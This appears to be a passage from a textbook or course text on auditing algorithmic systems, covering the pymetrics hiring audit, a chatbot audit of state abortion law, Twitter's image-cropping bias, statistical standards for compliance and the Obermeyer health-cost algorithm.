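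ORCAA was an outside firm, so audit-washing can also happen with external audits. But critics could at least compare HireVue's publicity with the report, in which ORCAA stated the limits of its audit. Readers could obtain the report by signing a non-disclosure agreement. After an internal audit, a company may release only the conclusion.

An audit can be critical of the company that commissioned it. In 2020 the outside lawyers Facebook had hired for a civil-rights audit published 89 pages of severe criticism, calling some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook promised to adopt more of the lawyers' proposals, but not all of them. The German Marshall Fund asks what it means to fail an audit when companies are required to do so little in response.

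### Would a standards board help?

Manheim and colleagues accept that internal audits are useful but argue that they cannot reassure the public. They write that it would be "farcical" for a company to refuse an outside audit of its accounts because its own staff had checked them, and no better for it to choose its own accounting standards.

Manheim and colleagues also argue that it must be possible for a company to fail an audit. During development, staff tend to fix each fault as they find it and then report a clean result. Under OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, for example, the company could respond to a high risk score by adding safeguards until it could argue that the risk was below a threshold it had set. Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report such failures even after the company has fixed them, because a patch often leaves the underlying weakness in place. This requirement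 could give staff a reason not to look for faults, so the paper says auditors should be suspicious of any company that has recorded no problems of its own.

However, outside auditors need agreed standards, and fixed standards for AI soon go out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a more capable model and gained the ability to interpret and create images. Manheim and colleagues therefore propose a permanent board to keep revising the standards for AI audits, with developers, auditors, regulators and people affected by AI taking part. The board would rely mainly on principles, because companies tend to gradually move up to any numerical limit.

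The hiring audits lend the idea some support. Brookings found the pymetrics audit far more thorough than HireVue's and attributed the difference partly to the lack of common standards. It suggested that under a clear standard, HireVue's audit might count only as a "case study or review".

The comparison with accountancy is weaker. Manheim and colleagues take the US Financial Accounting Standards Board as a model, but that board decides how companies draw up their accounts, not how auditors check them. A different body, created after Enron, oversees the auditors of listed companies, and Brookings notes that it has made limited use of its powers and that its effect is uncertain. US law has also required public companies to publish audited accounts since the 1930s. Without a similar law, AI companies could ignore such a board.

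The proposal is also inconsistent about the board's power. Manheim and colleagues say in one place that audits should establish facts and leave requirements to lawmakers, but in another that standard-setters should define tests that a model must pass before its development or release can continue. They leave the board's funding and structure for companies, auditors and governments to negotiate. The Gujarat trial suggests that whether the board works could depend on its funding.

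The case against relying on internal audits alone is convincing, but it doesn't establish that a board is needed to set the standards, because a regulator could set them instead. The argument for preferring a board is that regulators are too slow, but a board that has to get many groups to agree might be slow too.

### The pymetrics audit

pymetrics sold software that recommended job applicants on the basis of how they played a set of online games. For each client, it had 50 to 100 of the client's strong performers play the games, then trained a model to find applicants who played like them. It claimed that every model it released complied with the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for spotting discrimination. The rule compares groups by impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often, and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

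In summer 2020 researchers at Northeastern University checked this claim with the company's money and cooperation. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, published in 2021, call it a "cooperative audit", because the auditors were outsiders who had an insider's view of the code. They investigated five questions:

| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
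|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as promised? | Read the code | Yes, for five racial or ethnic groups and both sexes |
| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | Read the code and examined the training data | No |
| Could a dishonest client get a biased model past the test? | Supplied rigged training data | All their attempts failed |
| Could an employee release a biased model? | Reviewed the release procedure | The software allowed it, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer made it unlikely |
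| Does the way pymetrics fills in missing game data distort the test? | Repeated the test with other methods | Some groups had more missing data, but the results barely changed |

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, but their audit had many exclusions. They had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of groups, such as Black men. They did not examine whether the games predict performance at work, which they felt unqualified to judge. They also left out the models pymetrics customised for particular clients and its yearly re-tests of models already in use.

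Several safeguards protected their independence:

- **Payment.** pymetrics paid the university through a grant, in instalments, and the university had all the money before the auditors delivered their findings.
- **Publication.** The auditors could publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. Only code, data and internal manuals stayed confidential.
- **Secrecy.** They told pymetrics which product they would examine and that they might use invented data, but not which tests they would run.
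- **Openness.** They put the contract and the budget online.

Pymetrics employees co-wrote the published paper, but Wilson states in *Algorithm Audits* that the audit team alone wrote the original report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues). One section of that report is blank because pymetrics asked the auditors to remove proprietary details. The auditors explain that they accepted payment for the audit because a tradition of unpaid audits would exclude people who cannot afford to work for nothing and would exploit graduate students.

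These terms removed any risk that pymetrics would withhold the fee over a bad result. The company could still influence the scope, and the auditors had to trust that the code and data they received were genuine. The company also drew the random sample of past projects itself, although the auditors later watched an employee build and release a model and saw the same process.

The auditors also noted a problem they could not resolve. pymetrics tested each model on a reference group of past players who had stated their race and sex, and this group might differ from the people who would apply for the job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) has since studied the real applicants, using records of 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022. pymetrics provided the records but had no right to veto or edit the research.

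Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. pymetrics' own researchers had published similar totals and found no cause for concern. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did so, they found that in about 11% of the positions with enough data, the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and unlikely to be due to chance. Black applicants sent about a quarter of their applications to these positions. Only 40% of applicants had stated their race, so the figures are incomplete.

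None of this refutes the 2021 audit, which concerned tests before release, but it shows how much the audit's exclusions mattered. The auditors had not examined pymetrics' yearly re-tests, which the company said would catch models that were unfair to real applicants.

The product's later owner, Harver, made a broader claim in its note accompanying BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), an audit for a New York City bias-audit law. The note describes the findings as "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased", but complying with the law cannot establish that.

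### Dividing the work

Internal audits are better for questions that arise early and often, such as whether the latest version of a model is worse than the previous one or whether a dataset has too few faces of older people. Outside auditors cannot be present for every change, and companies worried about leaks will not show them everything. Outside audits are better when people outside the company have to rely on the answer, particularly if an honest answer could cost the company money.

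Outsiders may also be able to combine data from several organisations. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics got no recommendations from its software, more than chance would predict. An employer that audited only its own hiring could not have seen this.

Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which a permanent head of audit inside the company brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. This limits leaks, but the company still chooses the specialists. The repeat checks in Gujarat suggest another arrangement. A company like pymetrics could re-test all its models every year on real applicants, job by job, and keep the data. An outsider the company did not choose could then repeat the calculation for a random sample of models and publish the failures, including any the company had already fixed.

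## The five steps, and other ways to divide an audit

Employees and outsiders go about an audit in much the same way, even though they start with different access. The work has five steps:

1. The auditors state a hypothesis about how the system behaves and choose the standard they will judge it by.
2. They design a test that could prove the hypothesis wrong.
3. They collect data, usually by sending inputs to the system and saving the outputs.
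4. They analyse the data and compare the result with a baseline, which shows what acceptable behaviour would look like.
5. They publish a report that lets other people check the work.

The findings usually raise new questions, which become hypotheses for another audit, so the steps form a cycle. Different people often carry out the next audit. For example, the auditors of pymetrics worried that its reference group might not resemble real applicants, and five years later Bommasani and colleagues examined the real applicants' records.

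The hypothesis comes first because it helps auditors avoid mistaking chance for a problem. Someone who collects chatbot answers about all 50 US states and only then looks for a problem will always find a state that came last, even if the differences are pure luck. An auditor who predicted beforehand which states would do badly has much better evidence of a real problem when they do.

*Auditing AI* has a chapter and a flowchart on the steps of an audit, then separate chapters on interpreting the results and on what happens after the audit. In the five-step cycle, interpretation is part of the analysis, and what happens after the audit links the report to the next hypothesis.

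### An audit of chatbots on abortion law

Metaxa's lab at Penn prepared for its 50-state audit of chatbots with a pilot covering three states. Encarnación and Metaxa's *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?* describes the pilot in enough detail to follow it step by step.

After the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, ending the national right to abortion, Encarnación and Metaxa expected people to ask chatbots about the law. They cite a survey in which one adult in six used language models for important searches, such as those for medical information. They wanted to know how the wording of a question affects the answer, and whether the quality of the answers depends on the state. To answer the second question, an auditor can test the hypothesis that a chatbot answers questions about abortion law equally well for every state.

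Their standard was the law, so they wrote an answer key from state websites and from the summaries of three organisations that track abortion policy. They chose Alabama, which bans abortion; Pennsylvania, which allows it until 24 weeks but with many restrictions; and New Jersey, which sets no limit. They also expected each answer to include every relevant rule, and two people who ask the same question to get the same information, though neither expectation comes from a statute.

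For the test, the auditors wrote six questions based on posts by Reddit users. Three asked, in slightly different words, whether someone has to wait before getting a "D&C", a procedure that doctors use for abortions and other purposes. Only one of these mentioned abortion. The other three asked about restrictions in general, in increasing detail. The auditors put all six questions to the chatbots in a form that allowed long answers, then repeated four of them, asking for only a yes or no.

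In Alabama, whether a patient has to wait for a D&C depends on why the patient needs it. The auditors deliberately told the chatbot to say yes or no without giving it that reason, to see whether it would answer without the facts it needed. They counted any answer as wrong unless the chatbot declined to continue without more information. A developer could fairly object that this penalised the chatbot for following instructions. A score on such a question also measures caution as much as knowledge of the law.

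They tested ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, both of which newer models have since replaced. They typed every question by hand into a private browser window, three times for each state. After each run they cleared the browser history and deleted earlier chats, so that one answer could not influence the next. The amount of data follows from the design:

- Yes-or-no answers: 4 questions × 3 states × 2 chatbots × 3 runs = 72
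- Long answers: 6 questions × 3 states × 2 chatbots × 3 runs = 108

In the analysis, they compared the long answers with the key and found false or misleading statements in 34% of the answers. ChatGPT, for instance, described a mandatory 24-hour waiting period in New Jersey that does not exist. They also found that 45% of the long answers left out something relevant.

The states ranked differently on the two measures. New Jersey had the most incorrect long answers but the fewest incomplete ones, 2 out of 36, compared with 22 for Alabama and 25 for Pennsylvania. New Jersey has hardly any restrictions, so a chatbot's answer has little to leave out but can still include a rule that doesn't exist.

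The consistency figure depends even more on how consistency is defined. Only 19% of the sets of three long answers were consistent, and none of Alabama's were. But Encarnación and Metaxa counted answers as inconsistent if they cited different sources, even when the content was the same, and Gemini often changed its sources between runs. They admit that this could look like "artificial deflation", but argue that people asking about abortion should be able to rely on stable sources. The 19% figure therefore doesn't mean that the chatbots contradicted themselves in the other 81% of sets.

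### When the larger audit reversed the pattern

In the yes-or-no part of the pilot, the chatbots did best on Alabama, which has the strictest law, and worst on New Jersey. But in the full audit, they were less accurate on states with more restrictions.

The lab's full audit was much larger than the pilot, with thousands of responses and, according to Penn Engineering, an answer key that included exceptions such as those for sexual assault. The pilot had only 12 yes-or-no answers for each chatbot in each state, three for each of four questions, so a chatbot that misunderstood one question in all three runs would lose a quarter of its score. The full audit therefore deserves far more weight, and the pilot's ranking of states may mean very little.

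The wording of the questions could also have contributed. All four yes-or-no questions in the pilot asked whether a waiting period or a restriction exists. A chatbot that tends to say yes would be right about restrictions in Alabama and wrong in New Jersey, even if it knew neither state's law. Asking whether abortion is *allowed* would reverse this pattern. Auditors can check for this tendency by also asking each question in reverse, so that the correct answer flips.

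It also helps to know what a chatbot would score by guessing. Random guesses on yes-or-no questions are right about half the time, so North Dakota's 44% would be worse than chance if the questions took that form. That would suggest that a chatbot has wrong information, such as an old law, or tends to give the same answer, rather than that it simply lacks information.

Old information is a plausible cause in North Dakota. The Guttmacher Institute, which tracks reproductive-health policy, reports that the state reinstated its total ban in late 2025. Access in Wyoming and Missouri also changed that year. Encarnación and Metaxa counted 12 states with total bans, and Guttmacher later counted 13. An answer that was correct in the summer could be wrong by the end of the year, so an auditor has to date both the answer key and the responses. Repeating the audit on newer chatbots also requires a new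 key.

The lab also estimated how many people the errors could affect. It combined the error rates with national data on pregnancies by state and week, and concluded that more than 1.3 million people could be getting incorrect information at any given time. Metaxa calls the estimate extremely conservative, but mentions no data on how many pregnant people ask a chatbot about the law. It is safer to read the figure as the number of people who would be at risk of a wrong answer if they asked.

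The lab presented the audit in 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Its earlier paper on the pilot included all six questions, the reasons for each, and the scoring rules. Without those details, outsiders could not have noticed that the pilot's questions covered only restrictions, or that two answers could be scored "inconsistent" just for having different citations.

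### From a finding to the next hypothesis

The audit measured how often chatbots were wrong but did not establish why. Three possible explanations would each produce a different pattern of errors. If chatbots rely on old sources, they should make more mistakes where the law has changed recently. If complicated rules confuse them, they should do worse in states with many exceptions than in those with a simple ban. If they tend to say yes, reversing the questions should reverse the errors. An auditor could test all three explanations by making a few changes to the same questions.

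Researchers followed up a finding this way in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). They were regularly checking which topics OpenAI's models refuse to handle, and noticed new refusals on pages about abortion. The refusals could have been due to a change in the system or to chance, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. So they sent three of the pages to GPT-4.1 again, 100 times each.

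| Page | Earlier behaviour | Refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| "History of abortion" | Regularly refused | 100 |
| "Anti-abortion movements" | Not refused | 75 |
| "Skilled worker" (an unrelated page, for comparison) | Not refused | 0 |

The unrelated page showed that the model had not begun refusing everything. The page on anti-abortion movements shows why repeated trials matter. If a model refuses a request 75% of the time, a researcher who tries it once has a one-in-four chance of missing the problem. The researchers concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased, but they could only speculate about why, since OpenAI had announced no change of policy.

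Auditors also go back a step within a single audit. The Penn lab ran its pilot to improve the questions and scoring before collecting data for all 50 states. This is good practice as long as the auditors settle the hypothesis and scoring before they collect the main data, and report what they changed.

### SMACTR, a framework for audits inside a company

Raji, Smart and colleagues, who made the case for internal audits in 2020, divided them differently. Their framework, SMACTR, is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents, some written by the auditors and others by the people who build the product.

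| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for, which principles apply and whom it could harm | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who is responsible for what, interview them and list ways the product could fail | Map of the people involved; interview records; start of a failure analysis |
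| Artifact collection | Gather the developers' records and look for gaps | Checklist of required documents; model cards; datasheets |
| Testing | Try out the product and attempt to make it fail | Results of adversarial tests; chart of risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and recommend what to do | Plan for reducing risks; design history file; summary report |

Several of these documents come from older industries. Engineers use a failure analysis (short for "failure modes and effects analysis") to list every way a part could fail, what would follow and how likely each failure is. Medical device makers keep a design history file, a record of how they developed a product, so that an inspector can trace decisions later. Model cards and datasheets are newer. A model card describes what a model is for and how well it performs, ideally for different groups of people, and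 a datasheet describes where a dataset came from and what it contains.

Suppose a chatbot's developer used SMACTR to examine the same problem as the Penn lab. During scoping, the auditors would ask who is likely to consult the chatbot about abortion and what could happen to someone who got a wrong answer. During mapping, they would interview the staff responsible for legal and medical topics, and perhaps learn that nobody was tracking changes in state law. They would then collect the records of the model's training data, including the date the data end. In testing, they would question the chatbot much as the Penn lab did and chart each failure by its likelihood and potential harm, giving priority to wrong answers that are both common and dangerous. Finally, they would recommend a remedy, such as having the chatbot look up the current law, or advise the company to postpone the release.

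SMACTR has no separate step for a hypothesis, but every entry in the failure analysis can serve as one. For example, an auditor can test the entry "The chatbot describes a law that a state has repealed." The testing stage combines test design, data collection and much of the analysis, which are separate steps in the five-step cycle. SMACTR is therefore less helpful for deciding how many questions to ask or what to compare the answers with, but it is much more specific about the work before the test.

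An audit with black-box access has no artifact collection step, because outsiders have no internal records to collect. An internal team can learn from this step before any testing begins. If nobody can produce a datasheet for the training data, the team has learned something about how the company works, but it still has to test whether the chatbot gives wrong answers.

### Divisions for other purposes

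The EDPB's checklist, written for auditors who have the developer's cooperation, is organized around the system rather than a hypothesis. The auditors map the system, identify the "moments and sources of bias", test for bias and write an audit report. They may find a source of bias that no one had suspected and that an auditor with one hypothesis could easily miss. But auditors who test for many kinds of bias will find some apparent differences by chance.

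In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2025) divided an audit into seven stages to sort the tools that auditors use. The stages begin with discovering harms and end with advocacy, which means using the findings to press for change. The team interviewed 35 practitioners and reviewed roughly 400 tools. They found many tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but much less support for discovering harms or holding anyone accountable.

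Starting with the discovery of harms fills a gap in the five-step cycle, which begins with a hypothesis but does not cover where the hypothesis comes from. Encarnación and Metaxa did some of this discovery before writing a test, by taking their questions from Reddit.

| Division | Begins with | Adds to the five-step cycle | Leaves out or merges | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-step cycle | A hypothesis | – | Where the hypothesis comes from | A public report, then a new hypothesis |
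| SMACTR | The product's purpose and the company's principles | Interviews, internal records, a plan for repairs | Merges design, data collection and much of the analysis; no publication | Advice on changes and release |
| EDPB checklist | A description of the system | A search for every point where bias could enter | A hypothesis stated in advance | An audit report |
| Ojewale and colleagues | The discovery of harms | Advocacy after the findings | Advice on how to run a particular test | Pressure for change |

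The endings differ mainly because the auditors have different ways to bring about change. An internal team can take its findings to the people who decide whether to release the product, so a SMACTR audit can work without a public report. The Penn lab has no such influence over OpenAI or Anthropic. If it had sent its results only to the companies, chatbot users in North Dakota would not have known to check their answers elsewhere, and other researchers could not have questioned the method.

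The reason for adding advocacy is that publication alone may not be enough. Most of the auditors in the 2022 survey had recommended changes that nobody made. But if a group audits a system and also campaigns against it, the company can easily reply that the auditors had decided on the result beforehand. The best answer is to publish the hypothesis, the questions and the scoring rules, so that the company can run the test itself.

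## Forming the hypothesis and choosing the standard

Auditors begin by turning a suspicion into a hypothesis and deciding what result would count as a failure.

### Where suspicions come from

Many audits begin with one person's bad experience. Joy Buolamwini began the work that became Gender Shades after face-analysis software failed to detect her face unless she wore a white mask. Latanya Sweeney investigated Google's advertisements after finding her name linked to an arrest record. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) lists both among 15 cases in which people noticed a problem while simply using a system. In another case, an entrepreneur's Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although she had the better credit score and they filed joint tax returns.

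Other leads take more work to find. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 audits, mentions interviews in which Uber and Lyft drivers told researchers that the jobs the software assigned them often made no sense. Patents, press releases and leaks can reveal what a company wanted its algorithm to favour. Earlier audits are useful too, because companies often change their systems and an old finding may no longer hold.

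Sometimes users investigate together. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a picture on Twitter of a video call with a Black colleague. Twitter used software to crop wide pictures for its previews, and the preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. Madland flipped the picture so the two men changed sides, and the preview still showed only him. Other users put Barack Obama and the senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a long image, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was on. When someone suggested that the software might be choosing McConnell because of his red tie, a user swapped the two men's ties, and the preview still showed McConnell.

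These were real experiments, since each ruled out another explanation. But the users chose the pictures, and people are more likely to share a striking result than a dull one. One user ran a more careful test, with 92 pairs from a research collection of face photographs, and found that the software favoured Black faces. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), a study by Twitter staff, suggests that the plain white background in those photographs may explain the reversal, because the software seems to pick out strong contrasts.

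Users of Booking.com had an easier question to test. Guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category expected a total of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the site calculated 2.5. Anyone could repeat the test. A researcher who had noticed the problem as a guest later audited the site formally. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1 and let guests choose their own overall score.

Business owners on Yelp had a hypothesis that was much harder to test. They suspected that the site hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising, but they could not see whether the same reviews would have been shown if they had paid. According to Shen and colleagues, the complaint led to almost 700 lawsuits, none of them successful, while the Booking.com users proved their point but got little publicity. So the attention a complaint attracts is a poor guide to whether it is true. Li, Kingsley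 and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, collected 17,984 tweets from four user-led audits and concluded that spreading the news and expressing outrage seemed especially important in getting companies to respond. Twitter dropped its cropping algorithm in May 2021.

### From a suspicion to a testable statement

Bandy finds four common ingredients in successful audits: a system, a suspected behaviour, a baseline for comparison and a measure. It helps to divide the behaviour into the topic of the test, the attribute that varies and what the system ought to do. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, also starts with the audit question, because that question determines which users the auditors simulate and what those users do.

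Twitter's staff turned the users' complaint about race into a hypothesis like this:

| What to settle | The choice in the Twitter study |
|---|---|
| System | The model that scores each point in a picture by how likely people are to look at it |
| Topic | Pictures of two people side by side |
| Attribute that varies | The race and sex of the two people |
| Expected behaviour | The model favours neither group |
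| Baseline | Each group wins half the time |
| Measure | How often the highest-scoring point falls on the person from a given group |

They drew photographs of celebrities at random and made 10,000 pairs for each combination of groups. The model favoured women over men and, to a lesser extent, white people over Black people. It chose a white woman over a Black man in 63.5% of pairs. Chance could explain a deviation of only about one percentage point from 50%.

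Small changes to these choices can change an audit's result. When Yee and colleagues had the model score each photograph separately and then compared the scores, it favoured Black men over white men, the opposite of the original finding. The original test is closer to what users experienced, since Twitter cropped whole pictures.

Users had also complained that the software focused on women's bodies. In one preview of a picture of two men and two women, it had cut off both women's heads. Yee and colleagues tested 100 tall photographs of men and 100 of women. The crop missed the head in at most three of each, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt. They call this analysis preliminary. It also tested photographs of individuals rather than group pictures, so it does not fully answer the complaint.

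### Which standard, and how much slack

Bandy warns that auditors can almost always find a measure that suggests discrimination, and that companies can almost always find one that suggests fairness. The dispute over COMPAS shows how both sides can be right about the numbers. A paper by Joshua Loftus and colleagues, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, explains the two measures. ProPublica showed that COMPAS violated "equalised odds", which requires that people who behave the same way later have the same chance of a given prediction, whatever their race. The maker of COMPAS replied that its scores were "calibrated", meaning that people with the same prediction went on to reoffend at the same rate, whatever their race. Mathematicians have proved that a system cannot satisfy both conditions except in special cases, such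 as perfect predictions or groups that reoffend at equal rates. An auditor therefore has to decide which kind of fairness matters for the decision being audited, and should give the reasons before seeing the data.

A written rule settles part of this choice for the auditor, but the rule may be too narrow. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a paper on software for analysing DNA evidence, cites studies of hiring audits that could comply with New York City's law and still assess bias incompletely.

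The standard also has to specify how large a difference is acceptable. Suppose Twitter's model had chosen one group in 55% of 10,000 pairs and the other in 45%. Chance could hardly produce that gap, but the ratio of the two rates would be 45 ÷ 55 = 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The actual result for white women and Black men gives 36.5 ÷ 63.5 = 0.57, which does not. (The rule concerns hiring, and nobody has to apply it to photographs.)

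### Compliance as a formula

Cen and Alur write the standard as a function, *g*, that assigns a number to a system, *f*. The system complies if *g(f)* is at most 0. To require that a system select two groups at similar rates, for example, an auditor can define:

*g(f)* = |selection rate of group 1 − selection rate of group 2| − η

Here η (eta) is the largest gap the standard allows. If a system selects 40% of one group and 33% of the other, and the standard allows a gap of five percentage points, then *g(f)* = 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02. The result is above 0, so the system does not comply.

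The same form works for very different standards. For a promise that a chatbot will never be abusive, *g* could be the toxicity of its worst answer to a set of prompts, minus the highest toxicity allowed.

An auditor usually can't calculate *g(f)* exactly, because that would mean trying every possible input. The auditor has to infer from limited evidence whether *g(f)* is above 0, which requires a starting assumption called the null hypothesis.

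### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption. An auditor who presumes compliance starts from *g(f)* ≤ 0 and reports a breach only if there is strong evidence against it, much as a criminal court presumes innocence. The burden of proof is then on the auditor, and the company has no incentive to volunteer data because missing evidence works in its favour.

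An auditor who presumes non-compliance starts from *g(f)* > 0, and the system fails unless the evidence shows that it complies, so the company gains by disclosing more. If the only evidence about a hiring system were its decisions on ten applications, almost any system would pass under a presumption of compliance and fail under a presumption of non-compliance.

The presumption also determines which mistake the auditor guards against most carefully. Auditors set a tolerance, the highest acceptable chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. This limits how often they fail a compliant system if they presume compliance, or how often they pass a non-compliant one if they presume non-compliance. Presuming non-compliance seems more sensible where a failure could kill people and the company holds most of the evidence.

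Reversing the presumption works only if the standard allows some difference between two rates, because no amount of data can prove that they are exactly equal. Someone must also be able to penalise a failure, or the company can ignore it.

If the auditor presumes that a system complies, passing the audit does not prove that it does, because the auditor may have had too little evidence to show a breach.

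### An invented résumé screener

Suppose an employer uses software to screen résumés for customer-service jobs. The software either advances an applicant to a recruiter or rejects the application. Some rejected applicants from group B compare notes online and find that friends from group A with similar records got through. An outside auditor with black-box access decides to test the screener, and settles the following:

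- System: the version in use on the dates of the test, with the employer's own settings.
- Topic: applications for customer-service jobs.
- Attribute that varies: the applicant's group, which the name on the résumé suggests.
- Expected behaviour: the group makes no difference to whether a résumé advances.
- Baseline: the rate at which the screener advances equivalent résumés with group A names.
- Measure: the impact ratio, here group B's rate divided by group A's.

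The null hypothesis is that the screener advances résumés from both groups at the same rate, which means setting η to 0 in Cen and Alur's formula. The auditor suspects that group B does worse, but will also report a difference in group B's favor, because the 92 trials on Twitter showed that a suspicion about the direction can be wrong.

The standard is the four-fifths rule. If the screener advances 25% of the résumés from group A, it has to advance at least 20% of those from group B. The auditor must determine both whether there is a real difference between the groups and whether it is large enough to breach the standard. The number of résumés needed depends on both questions.

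The auditor keeps the four-fifths rule because employers already use it, but commits to also reporting differences too small to violate it. One could argue for a stricter standard, since the rule is for comparing real applicants, who may differ in their qualifications. If the résumés are equivalent apart from the names, even an impact ratio of 0.9 would be hard to justify.

### Harms that nobody predicted

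The main objection to setting a hypothesis in advance is that auditors find only what they thought to look for. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from software that writes captions for images. After the release, users pointed out that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Twitter also said it had tested its cropping software for bias before using it. Auditors may not share the background of the people a system harms, and users often use a product in ways its makers did not expect.

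Auditors have good reason to explore a system before testing it. In 2021 Twitter published its image-cropping code and held a competition for outsiders to find other kinds of bias, which Li and colleagues describe as the industry's first. Like red teaming, this kind of exploratory audit can reveal harms that nobody had imagined, but it doesn't show how common they are, so an auditor still has to test each discovery on new data.

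Auditors can also change which inputs they focus on during a test, if they account for this in their calculations. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) treats an audit as a series of bets. The auditors first set a minimum score, say 90% correct answers, and the size of the smallest group of inputs they care about. The null hypothesis is that the system reaches the minimum in every group at least that large. At each step, the auditors choose a group they suspect, draw a case from it at random and bet that the system will get it wrong.

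In the simplest version, the auditors multiply their imaginary money after each answer by the probability of that answer if the system were, say, 70% accurate, and divide by its probability if the system were 90% accurate. A wrong answer triples the money (0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3), and a right one reduces it by about a fifth (0.7 ÷ 0.9 = 0.78). If the null hypothesis is true, no way of choosing the groups makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake is at most 5%. Auditors who reach 20 times their stake can therefore report a failure, however they chose the groups and whenever they stopped. Three wrong answers at the start would be enough, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. In experiments, the researchers sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 cases.

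A pass is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues test for one with a second null hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a failing group. Rejecting this hypothesis shows that the system passed one particular search, which is little evidence of safety if the auditor was weak.

The method answers much of the objection because auditors no longer have to predict where a system will fail. However, they still have to recognize failures. No betting strategy would have found the problem if the people scoring the captions had not noticed that a mosque was mislabeled as a church.

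### Passing with the wrong goal

A system can also do the wrong job equally well for every group. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The software was supposed to find the people with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

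The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The software did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who used accurate cost predictions as the standard would have passed the software.

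Obermeyer and colleagues instead compared the patients' health. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' needs.

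The best-known figure from the study comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the qualifying score with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a separate experiment, they trained new algorithms on the same kind of data to predict different things:

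| What the algorithm predicted | Black share of the 3% at highest risk | Share of all costs in that 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in that 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share, but the effect was much smaller than in the simulation. The maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Together, the maker and the researchers found that predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

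Obermeyer and colleagues were testing a hypothesis, so the case is not an argument against using one. They succeeded because they took their standard from the programme's purpose, not the software's target. This is harder than it sounds. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the software, because cost is reliable and well measured. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later study of the same case, notes that tools of this kind are often designed to predict spending.

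Auditors can test the choice of target directly if they have data on the alternatives. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared the same three targets using the records of only 1,024 patients. But auditors can use this method only to choose among quantities that someone has recorded.

### The proposed power test

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, draw a broader lesson from the health algorithm. They fear "bias laundering", in which an institution makes a political choice about what to predict, auditors check only the technical result, and the public then sees the policy as approved. They want every audit of an important system to answer four questions:

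1. Who defined the problem, what alternatives did they consider, and which proxies did they use?
2. Who controls the data, the model and the contracts, and can the institution switch to another supplier?
3. Who benefits, and who bears the errors and the cost of appealing?
4. Who can contest a decision and get it corrected?

They say the figure rose to 46.5% because a closer measure of need replaced cost, but this confuses the simulation with the change of target. They propose adding these questions to existing impact assessments and purchasing rules, so the test would not need a new regulator.

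Asking the first question would have revealed the use of cost but might not have stopped it. Obermeyer and colleagues call the maker's choice reasonable on its face, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the whole industry predicted costs. The comparison with patients' health exposed the harm.

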